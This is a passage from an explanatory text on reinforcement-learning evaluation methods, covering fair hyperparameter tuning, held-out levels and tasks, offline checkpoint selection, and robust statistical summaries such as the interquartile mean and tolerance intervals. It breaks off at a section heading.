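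### The bootstrapped version

One way to measure the uncertainty of the choice is to repeat the entire tuning experiment with new seeds, say 100 times, and report the average and spread of the results. With 50 settings and ten runs each, this takes 50,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a cheaper version that reuses one set of runs:

1. Run each setting ten times.
2. For each setting, draw ten of its scores at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
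3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and report the mean and spread of the recorded values.

This takes 500 runs instead of 50,000, and the spread reflects the chance that a different setting would have won. But the recorded value is still the highest of several noisy averages, and the resampling adds more noise. For ten equally good settings with a standard error of 10, the procedure would report about 121 on average, which overestimates performance by more than the 115 from taking the best score. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the setting on the drawn scores and measuring it on the scores left out, about a third of the runs when there are ten per setting.

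### Equal tuning for both algorithms

Neither remedy corrects for a baseline having received less attention. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers know their own algorithm better than anyone and have often spent months adjusting it. As a minimum, they recommend testing the same number of settings for every algorithm. For example, a researcher could test six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter and a three-by-two grid for an algorithm with two. With an automatic search, each algorithm should get the same number of trials, steps and seeds.

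They also warn about algorithms that extend an older one. Suppose a researcher adds a component with one new hyperparameter to DQN, keeps DQN's published settings and tunes only the new hyperparameter on the test task. The new algorithm may beat DQN simply because the researcher had one more number to adjust on that task.

*Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) reports how many hyperparameter combinations were tried for each method and environment. Its own method got 16 per environment, two baselines got a similar number, and a third got many more. Each chosen combination then ran on only five seeds, so luck in the final runs is more likely to distort the comparison than unequal tuning.

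Giving algorithms the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee that they are tuned equally well. Sixteen trials can cover one hyperparameter finely, but a grid over four hyperparameters allows only two values of each, and a poorly chosen range can make all sixteen useless. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing on environments where the baseline's inventors have already tuned it, and giving the baseline a small advantage when in doubt.

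Tuning does not always require a large budget. Eimer and colleagues compared automatic searches with the published settings for IDAAC, an algorithm whose inventors had used 810 tuning runs. The comparison covered three games from Procgen, a suite with automatically generated levels. With 64 runs, the search method DEHB found settings that had an average rank of 1.0 on new seeds, against 1.3 for the published ones. Other search methods did worse, so the description of the experiment should also include the search method.

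### Measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters

An algorithm that works well with many settings is easier to use than one that needs a careful search. The simplest way to study how much the settings matter is a sensitivity curve, which plots average return against the values of one hyperparameter. For learning rates, researchers usually test values spaced by powers of two. A flat curve means the choice matters little, while a narrow peak means the algorithm will be hard to tune on a new task. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the researcher should extend the range, because a better value may lie beyond it.

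These curves handle one hyperparameter at a time and usually one task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single number for several hyperparameters and tasks. They first put the scores for each task on a common scale, where 0 is the 5th percentile of all results on that task and 1 is the 95th. Then:

sensitivity = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score of the best single setting for all tasks)

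For example, suppose there are two tasks and three settings.

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Tuning separately on each task gives 1.0 and 0.9, an average of 0.95. The best single setting, R, averages 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25. A paper that tuned on each task would therefore report a score 0.25 higher than someone who had to use one setting everywhere would get.

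Adkins and colleagues used this measure to compare seven versions of PPO on five simulated robots. They tried 625 settings of each version, with 200 runs per setting and robot, totaling more than 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps. Six versions rescaled some of the numbers that PPO learns from, which many researchers expect to make tuning easier. None of the six both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. The three that rescaled PPO's advantage estimates scored higher after tuning but were more sensitive, and in two of them sensitivity rose by more than performance. Someone who could not tune these versions for each robot would therefore lose much of their improvement.

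They also count how many hyperparameters a researcher has to tune for each task to reach 95% of the best score. Some versions levelled off after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while others kept improving with each one. The ranking of two versions could change with the number of hyperparameters tuned.

The sensitivity measure depends on the choice of tasks. Adkins and colleagues note that adding easy tasks, on which every setting does well, could make an algorithm look less sensitive. The measure is also subject to maximisation bias. The best score on a single task is noisier than an average over five tasks, so an experiment with few runs will tend to overstate sensitivity. This effect should be small with 200 runs per setting. Adkins and colleagues also exclude from their averages any runs that diverged, and any settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs. Patterson and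 colleagues advise against discarding such runs because divergence may be a genuine failure.

### Steps spent on tuning

Like Atari scores at 100,000 steps, a learning curve leaves out the steps spent on hyperparameter search, so an algorithm that is sensitive to its hyperparameters can look sample-efficient. Suppose algorithm C reaches a return threshold after 400,000 steps, but only with settings found by trying 50 combinations for 1 million steps each, while algorithm D needs 800,000 steps with its default settings. C looks twice as fast on a learning curve, but someone with a single new robot would need 50.4 million steps to tune and train C and 0.8 million to train D.

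The search might still be worthwhile if its result can be reused. C saves 400,000 steps per robot, so after 125 robots it has saved as many steps as the search used, provided the same settings suit all of them. Default settings also come from someone's earlier search, whose steps are usually impossible to count. A reasonable rule is to count the steps a new user would have to repeat and state the size of the original search separately.

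*Position* (2024), a paper on agents that never stop learning, suggests instead tuning an agent for only k% of its planned lifetime, then running the chosen settings for the whole of it. With k = 10, each trial of C would take 100,000 steps, and the search would take 5 million steps instead of 50 million. The risk is that short trials may favour settings that learn fast and then stagnate, as the best settings for the small Atari budget often did at the large one. A real user would face the same risk, since nobody can tune an agent over its full deployed lifetime in advance.

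### Tuning budgets on the axis of a plot

Recent work on offline reinforcement learning counts the tuning budget as part of the score. Here an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded data without acting in the environment. ("Offline" has a different meaning in "offline return".) Researchers still often run many trained policies in the environment to choose the best one. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that this makes published scores hard to compare, because they reflect both the algorithm and an unreported amount of testing.

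Their procedure starts with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same for every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges and record the returns of many episodes for each. They then use these records to simulate a search. Each simulation picks eight of the policies at random and tests them one episode at a time, favouring those that have scored well or been tested rarely. After each episode, it records the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. They run 500 simulations and plot the average result against the number of test episodes. The plot avoids maximisation bias because it shows the chosen policy's true return instead of the score that got it chosen.

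*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this procedure to report results for its method, BGP, after 1 to 200 test episodes on a maze task for a simulated ant. After one episode, BGP had an expected success rate of 65%, compared with 53%, 42% and 39% for three baselines tuned for the task, and it improved little after 35 episodes. This is good evidence that BGP needs little tuning within its range, though only on one task. The procedure doesn't count any experiments that went into choosing the range.

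### How many trials are enough

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of settings tried affects the results. They used 114 datasets to train ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, usually trying about 200 settings for each pair of algorithm and dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari games, the ranking settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best score kept rising. Some of that rise may be maximisation bias.

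Omi and colleagues also found that results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset they checked, and in 83% after they removed outliers. A researcher who tries three settings on 20 seeds each may therefore get precise results for three poor settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar, so extra seeds become more useful once a search has found good candidates. To avoid relying on a single setting that scored well by chance, they scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of settings, which gave nearly the same results as separate runs on new seeds.

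For users who cannot run 25 trials, they looked for better defaults. They pooled the best 10% of trials from each training environment and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. They tested these defaults for six algorithms on 25 environments not used to choose them. The interquartile mean, on a scale where 1 matches the policy that produced the data, rose from 0.47 with a popular library's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning on each task reached 0.93, so the new defaults recovered half of the gain without any trials on the new task. Results like this depend on which tasks are used to choose the settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions varied more when it tuned on two of its six tasks than on three.

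Omi and colleagues ran every trained policy for 100 test episodes, about 16 million episodes in all. Someone who adopts their defaults does not have to repeat those episodes, but a researcher who invents a new algorithm has no such results and must run the search.

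## Ways of restoring a split: held-out levels, games and tuning tasks

Researchers cannot cross-validate on an agent's own records, because the records depend on the policy that produced them. They can still hold out other things, such as some levels of a game, whole tasks, test questions, or part of a log that someone else recorded, and this choice determines what they can claim.

### CoinRun and Procgen

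The best-known attempt began with CoinRun, a simple game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They objected that training and testing in the same environment gives little insight into how an agent copes with new situations. In CoinRun, a program generates each level from a seed number. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle is fatal. The coin is the only reward, so the score is in effect the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches it.

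Nine PPO agents trained for 256 million steps each. Eight practised on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a random level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Each policy was then frozen and tested on new levels from the same generator. The whole experiment was run five times, and the table shows the average scores for the larger of two networks.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Gap |
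|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

An agent trained on 100 levels almost never failed on them, but it failed on a third of the new ones. Training scores also understated the difference between the two networks. With 500 training levels, the smaller network scored 97.9 on those levels and the larger one scored 99.2, but on new levels they scored 70.5 and 80.3.

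The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. In a maze game, a gap of 11.7 points between training and test scores remained with 16,000 training levels and closed only at 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The rise is unusual because a larger training set usually lowers the training score in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum.

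Once Cobbe and colleagues could measure the gap between training and test scores, they could also test methods that supervised learning uses against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Most reinforcement-learning researchers had ignored these methods, which bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. Several of them helped, and so did adding randomness to the agent's actions. Cobbe and colleagues compared different penalties by their scores on the test levels, so the test set also served as a validation set. A separate validation set would be easy to add, because the generator can produce as many levels as needed.

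Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Repeating this experiment regularly would take too much compute, so they recommend training on 500 levels, or on 200 in an easier version of the games, and testing on new ones. To measure sample efficiency, they use the full range of levels for both training and testing. Researchers can therefore report sample efficiency and generalisation as separate scores.

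Cobbe and colleagues also ran an experiment that imitated the usual Atari set-up. The agent always started on the same first level and moved through a fixed sequence, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but when the levels were put in random order, it was clear that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general. Sticky actions would only partly solve this problem, because an agent can learn to cope with randomly repeated actions and still have seen only a narrow set of situations.

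A NeurIPS 2020 competition was based on Procgen, and *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes it as the first competition to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. Held-out levels are still used, for example in the sealed panel of maps in the 2026 grid-world audit. They support the claim that a policy can handle new levels from the same generator, but a CoinRun agent that passes this test may still fail in a maze.

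### Five games for tuning

Bellemare and colleagues proposed a different split for the Atari games, in which researchers tune their algorithm on five games, fix the settings, and then train and score new agents on the others. This tests whether settings chosen on a few games also work on others. It does not test whether a policy generalises, because each agent still learns the game on which it is scored.

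Castro observes that this practice has become less common and researchers now often tune and report on the same games. One likely reason is competition, since an algorithm tuned on every game will usually beat one tuned on five. The split also separates tuning from evaluation less well than it did, because researchers often start from published settings chosen by people who had already seen results on the other games. Patterson and colleagues add that nobody knows much about how to choose the tuning games. Castro asks researchers to name both sets, keep them separate if possible, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation games.

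An older proposal replaces the single task with a family of similar ones. In papers from 2009 and 2011, Shimon Whiteson and colleagues warned against fitting algorithms to particular environments and suggested drawing test tasks at random from variants of classic ones. A researcher could, for example, vary the engine power, starting position and sensor readings in Mountain Car, tune on some versions and test on others. Success would show that the algorithm, with settings chosen in advance, works on variants of Mountain Car within the limits the researcher chose, but not that it works on other problems.

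### One setting for every task

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* asks whether an algorithm has a single setting that works across a whole collection of tasks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average across tasks.
4. Run that setting many more times on every task, and report the results.

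On the common scale, a run's score is the share of all recorded runs on that task, from every algorithm and setting, that scored lower. If the runs on a task scored 10, 20, 40 and 80, a score of 40 becomes 2/4 = 0.5. This prevents a task with large rewards from dominating the average, but the converted score depends on which algorithms took part, so adding a weak algorithm would raise the others' scores.

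Patterson and colleagues tested the cross-environment procedure on six small control tasks with four algorithms. They ran each hyperparameter setting 250 times on each task to establish the true ranking, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. In papers that tuned separately for each task with three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong 47% of the time on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World, a grid in which the agent has to avoid a drop. With 30 runs, it was still wrong 22% of the time on Acrobot and 14% on Cliff World. The cross-environment procedure, also with three runs per setting, gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 papers. However, ranking algorithms on their average over six tasks is easier, and the procedure's rankings on individual tasks were less consistent.

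Requiring one setting also exposed failures that separate tuning had hidden. DeepQ, a neural-network algorithm, looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one setting for all six tasks it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and LunarLander. In some of the simulated papers, scores fell by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The final runs use the same tasks that were used to choose the setting, so the procedure doesn't hold out any task. It supports the claim that one setting is good enough for these tasks. Choosing the setting on two of the six tasks and testing it on all six made the ranking of the algorithms extremely variable, even with 100 runs per setting instead of three. On LunarLander, DQN often did worse than random with settings chosen on the other tasks. Five tuning games may therefore also be too few for Atari, although the evidence comes from four algorithms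 on small tasks.

A larger application tested whether the type of exploration noise matters for DDPG, the algorithm in the SAC comparison. DDPG originally explored with noise in which successive values are similar, but later researchers used independent noise without showing that it worked as well. The study tested 36 settings of DDPG on 28 simulated control tasks and ran the chosen settings 30 times per task. It found no meaningful difference overall between the two kinds of noise, and the older kind was better on only 10 of the 28 tasks.

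### Leaving one environment out

Patterson and colleagues spell out their analogy between environments and data points as a form of cross-validation. Suppose a researcher has n environments that resemble the one where the algorithm will work. A search over all n finds the setting to deploy. To estimate how well it will do, the researcher repeats the search n times, leaving out a different environment each time, and runs the setting from each search on the environment that was left out:

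estimate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the performance on environment i of the setting chosen without it.

Holding out tasks during tuning can change the estimate a lot, as the two tasks that illustrated hyperparameter sensitivity show. Setting P scored 1.0 on task 1 and 0.2 on task 2, Q scored 0.3 and 0.9, and R scored 0.7 on both. Tuning on both tasks together selects R. Tuning only on task 2 selects Q, which scores 0.3 on task 1, and tuning only on task 1 selects P, which scores 0.2 on task 2. The average of these two held-out scores is 0.25, far below the 0.95 that tuning each task separately would give. This estimate is probably too pessimistic about R, because each search saw only one task. With ten environments, each search would see nine.

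The scheme can also help configure the search itself, for example by choosing how many runs to give each setting. Patterson and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has used it, and that it might have unexpected biases. It also needs a set of environments similar to the real one. Someone who wants to control a physical plant rarely has other plants to practise on and would have to look for simulators that resemble it.

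### Learning rules tested on new benchmarks

Researchers who train a program to discover learning algorithms also need a split, to check whether the algorithms work outside the training environments. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) discovered a learning rule using only toy environments, and agents trained with it reached a non-trivial level of performance on Atari games.

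*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger version. A neural network replaces the hand-written formula that tells an agent how to update its policy. Many agents learn in parallel in different environments using the same network, and the system adjusts the network in the direction that would have improved their performance. The researchers then freeze the network and use it to train new agents in other environments.

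Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives its interquartile mean on Atari as 13.86, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. This is a training score, because the same games shaped the rule. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also performs well on the held-out environments Procgen, DMLab-30 (a set of three-dimensional tasks), Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, some of which have very different observations and actions from Atari.

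Adding Procgen and DMLab-30 to the discovery set then produced a stronger rule, Disco103, but left only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban as held-out benchmarks. In all these tests the agents learned each new task from scratch, so the results apply to the learning rule and don't show that any policy generalises.

The new agents' learning curves do not include the steps used to discover the rule that trains them. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up, estimates that discovering Disco57 took about 34.2 billion steps, compared with 224.8 million for its own rules. It also shortened the agents' training during discovery to between 100,000 and 1 million steps, mainly to save money. Its tests train new agents for 4 million steps, so they hold out the later part of training as well as the environments. A rule that only produced fast early gains would probably do badly in that later part, much as settings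 tuned for 100,000 Atari steps often do badly in longer training.

### Test questions for language models

Language models that learn to answer questions by reinforcement learning have ordinary test sets. The correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same whatever the model writes, so researchers can hold some problems out of training, as they would hold out some houses when training a model to predict prices.

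Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined whether these test sets still show anything. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then gave both the test. Their measure is the relative difference:

gap = (score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) / score after training on test questions

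The table shows some of their results for models with 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

With reinforcement learning, practising on the exact test questions gave almost no advantage. It did help in supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions. On MATH the model scored 64.2 after imitating answers to the test questions and 42.0, or 35% lower, after imitating detailed solutions to the training questions.

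Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions from the same source can no longer separate good methods from better ones. But a gap of zero could also reflect good generalisation. The HeadQA results fit this reading, since training raised the score by 23 points and the model gained as much from other questions as from the test questions themselves. Either way, the test set measures how well a model does on more questions of the same kind. Chen and colleagues' error margins come from repeated tests of the finished models, so they do not include differences between training runs.

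The average can also hide which questions a model fails. Chen and colleagues divided MATH into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The five models had almost the same average score across all levels, but those trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. In an invented example, one model scores 95, 90, 80, 60 and 25 on the five levels and another scores 78, 76, 72, 66 and 58. Both average 70, but the second scores more than twice as high on the hardest level.

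Chen and colleagues therefore ask for separate scores at each level of difficulty. In a follow-up experiment, models trained on the harder levels also averaged higher on a test set with equal numbers of problems from each level. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the same test set.

### Evaluation from logged data

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually train on the whole fixed log of data, although it resembles the datasets that supervised learning splits. They then report the final return in the environment, which doesn't show how much data the algorithm needed.

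Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, propose releasing the log gradually. Training starts with 5,000 records, and the algorithm then receives one new record for each learning update. At regular intervals the researchers test the current policy in the environment and plot its return against the number of records released so far. Readers can compare the resulting learning curve with those of online algorithms. Dividing the return with half the log by the return with all of it gives a simple measure of data efficiency.

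On a popular collection of logs from simulated robots, most algorithms reached about 90% of their final return with half the data. On logs from a mediocre policy, they stopped improving before they had received 300,000 of the million records. Sujit and colleagues suspect that the logs lack variety, so the benchmark may be too easy to show which algorithms make good use of more data. Because each new record brings one update, the curve of return against data also mixes the effect of more data with the effect of more training. The method holds back later records at first, but it still scores the policy by running it in the environment.

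Someone without access to the environment has to judge a policy from held-out records alone. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) show how poorly this can work in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models*. They recorded 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander and trained a network to predict what happens after each action, using 750 episodes for training and 122 for validation. To land the spacecraft, a planner simulated hundreds of action sequences inside the network at every step and carried out the first action of the best one.

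In one run, the planner's smoothed return reached 153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after about 380, while the error on the validation episodes kept falling. Five of eight runs with the same data and settings collapsed. Two runs with the same seed, on different types of graphics card, finished at around −32 and around 158. In one comparison, the run with the best final return had the worst validation error.

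Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign of collapse that could be computed from only the network and the log. They screened 108 summary statistics on 17 runs, and none predicted collapse better than would be expected by chance when testing that many. The best candidate had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the original runs, but only −0.17 and −0.09 in 12 new ones. They also withdrew a claim from earlier versions of the paper that their own measure could pick good checkpoints.

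The explanation the researchers favour is the same problem that arose with saved maze records. The validation episodes contain states that human pilots reached, while the planner's own actions take it through hundreds of other states. Validation error does not always mislead, since none of eight runs collapsed on a second task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The researchers recommend using a small number of real test episodes instead of validation error.

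Held-out episodes were useful for a different purpose in the same paper. Smolyanskiy and Shock compared a policy trained inside the network with one trained in the real game, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints for each. The two policies scored 217 and 193 on the episodes used to choose the checkpoints. On 100 new episodes they scored 190 and 184, a difference within the noise. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the network-trained policy was better.

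### Does a single task need a split?

A split tests generalisation, which some users don't need. An engineer who wants to cool one data centre cares only how the algorithm performs in that building. Patterson and colleagues accept this limit of their leave-one-out scheme. Learning quickly and generalising well are also separate abilities. Cobbe and colleagues noted in their CoinRun study that well-chosen hyperparameters may speed up learning without improving performance on new levels.

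Castro replies that most researchers do not study Atari games for their own sake but hope their methods will be useful on real problems, so a result that holds only for the tuning games does not serve that aim. Patterson and colleagues make the related point that a ranking is an implicit recommendation of which algorithm to use on similar tasks. Such a recommendation is a claim about tasks outside the experiment, so it needs evidence from some of them.

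This reply holds against a paper that recommends an algorithm for general use, but it gives the engineer no reason to test a policy in other buildings. The engineer does need held-out evidence about hyperparameters, because nobody can try dozens of settings on a working cooling system. The settings have to be chosen elsewhere, so the engineer needs to know how well they transfer between tasks. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which presents the Dreamer algorithm, retuning an algorithm to move from video games to robotics takes substantial effort, expertise and computation. The cross-environment benchmark tested five algorithms, including DQN and DDPG, and none performed well across its tasks with a single setting.

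## Summarising many runs: robust rankings or explanatory experiments

Even when researchers tune two algorithms fairly, they still have to draw a conclusion about each one from a set of runs, and rare failures make this difficult. Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN on PuddleWorld, a small task in which the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding puddles that reduce its reward. Most runs end with similar, high returns, but about 5% end far below the rest. A researcher who trains ten agents therefore has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no failures.

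Ten runs can all succeed even when an algorithm occasionally fails badly, and the usual confidence interval can then miss the true average. Suppose 95% of an algorithm's runs score about 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and the other 5% score −300. The true average is 80, but ten runs without a failure will average about 100, with a 95% interval from about 96 to 104. When Patterson and colleagues drew ten successful DQN runs, four kinds of interval missed the average estimated from 250 runs. Another kind, which assumes very little about the scores, contained that average but covered most of the possible range. With that method, they needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for a less cautious one.

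They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals on PuddleWorld and 30 for an accurate average. These numbers look a little low, because if 5% of runs fail, there is still a 21% chance that none of the 30 runs will. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs.

### Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals

A confidence interval shows how certain the researcher is about the average:

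average ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the n scores. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. With enough runs, the interval becomes very narrow, however much the scores differ between runs. In the invented example, it would narrow around 80, although no run scores 80.

The formula assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. Researchers can avoid this assumption with the bootstrap, the resampling method that Patterson and colleagues also use for tuning. They average each of perhaps 10,000 resampled sets and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. But if none of the original ten runs failed, no resampled set will contain a failure.

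A tolerance interval describes the spread of individual runs by giving a range that contains a chosen share of all the agents an algorithm would produce, with a chosen level of confidence. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 50 times on Mountain Car and plotted the range that should contain 90% of agents, with 95% confidence. As the number of runs grows, this range settles at the true spread instead of shrinking to zero. Someone who will train and deploy a single agent should care more about this range than about the average.

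Tolerance intervals also need many runs. The simplest kind extends from the lowest score to the highest. With ten runs, it has only a 26% chance of covering at least 90% of future agents. Raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs, so 50 runs was a sensible choice.

The average can also misrepresent a typical run. In 1,000 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, the average final return was about −425, but most runs finished near −450 and a minority near −250. Patterson and colleagues suggest also plotting individual runs, including the one with the median score, whose curve fluctuated much more than the average curve. They advise against error bars of one standard error, which cover the true average only about two-thirds of the time even when the scores are normally distributed.

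### The interquartile mean and related measures

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note that few researchers have the computing power for dozens of runs. Five runs on each of 50 Atari games at the large budget take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore look for summaries that remain informative with three to ten runs per task.

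The table shows invented human-normalised scores for two algorithms, X and Y, with four runs on each of four games.

| Game | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0, 5.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 3.0, 3.0 |

To compute the interquartile mean, a researcher pools an algorithm's 16 scores, drops the lowest four and the highest four, and averages the other eight. For Y, those eight scores range from 0.4 to 1.1.

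| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Median of the four game averages | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.33 |

X has the higher mean only because of game 4. The median resists such outliers, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the two. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, here 1. How far a run exceeds the target makes no difference, but every shortfall counts in full.

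A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each level. In the example, 56% of X's runs and 63% of Y's score above 0.5, but 25% of X's and 13% of Y's score above 2.5. The two curves cross, so neither algorithm is better at every level.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other on the same game, averaged over the games. Ties count as half a win. Counting ties this way, Y wins 15 of the 16 possible pairings on game 1. Y's chances on the four games are 0.94, 0.84, 0.63 and 0, which average 60%. This measure ignores the size of each win.

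Agarwal and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. They resample the runs separately within each game, compute the summary for the new set of scores, and repeat. Pooling the games gives the method more data. Agarwal (2021), in *RLiable*, a short summary of the paper, points out that three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 scores. In tests on Atari 100k, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Because every resample uses the same games, the intervals apply to new runs on those games, not to results on other games.

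### Atari 100k with 100 runs per algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues tested five algorithms on Atari 100k, with 100 runs of each on all 26 games. The algorithms were CURL, DrQ, SPR and two retuned versions of Rainbow, DER (the data-efficient Rainbow described earlier) and OTR. They then drew smaller sets of runs at random, 100,000 times, to see what papers with fewer runs could have reported.

The published medians, based on 5 to 20 runs, were too high for CURL, DrQ and SPR and too low for DER. The new runs suggested that DER was better than OTR, reversing the published order. CURL's published lead over DER was mostly due to a different scoring protocol, similar to taking the best score during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

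A median from a few runs is also biased. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a version of DrQ. Researchers would need 50 to 100 runs per game for a trustworthy median, well above the 20 or 30 that many consider enough. To compare the median with the interquartile mean, Agarwal and colleagues took two sets of SPR runs and raised every score in one set by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs with the median and detecting a 10% improvement took 100, while the interquartile mean required far fewer.

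The same tools weakened several published claims on other benchmarks. On six tasks from DeepMind Control, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of being improvements, and one had a 40% to 50% probability.

### Trimming and short episodes

The interquartile mean can also discard the runs that matter most. In the example, Y scored 0.0 in one run on game 3. If that score had been −5, the interquartile mean would still be 0.75, while the optimality gap would nearly double, from 0.33 to 0.64. On a single task like PuddleWorld, where 5% of runs fail, the interquartile mean would normally discard every failure.

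Patterson and colleagues raise this objection because they saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. Some agents in LunarLander flew off into space, and some in Cliff World learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. Dropping these runs would hide a real defect of the algorithm. After talking to the measure's inventors, they add that it was meant for collections of tasks. In Atari, some games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and both kinds can distort an average.

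This reply justifies using the interquartile mean for a suite of games, but it only partly answers the objection, because trimming the pooled runs drops bad runs on ordinary games along with those on impossible ones. A paper that reports this mean should also report a measure of the lower tail, such as the optimality gap or the average of the worst runs.

Short episodes can hide failures before anyone summarises the runs. In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the top of the hill. Researchers usually end an episode after a maximum number of steps and move the car back to the start. Early versions of the task had no cutoff, and agents often needed a few thousand steps in the first episode. In 2016, OpenAI Gym introduced a cutoff of 200 steps.

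Suppose three agents reach the top in 150 steps and a fourth would need 5,000. Their average return is −1,363 with a cutoff of 10,000 steps, −238 with a cutoff of 500 and −163 with a cutoff of 200. With the shortest cutoff, the fourth agent appears only 50 points worse than the others. Patterson and colleagues measured this effect with EQRC, an algorithm that uses a neural network. With shorter cutoffs, its average return was much better and its runs varied much less.

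In Mountain Car, episode cutoffs also make the task easier, because they free the car from places where it would otherwise be stuck. Some limit is still sensible, since one unlucky episode could use up a whole run. Patterson and colleagues recommend a cutoff of at least 10,000 steps for this task.

### Comparing runs in pairs

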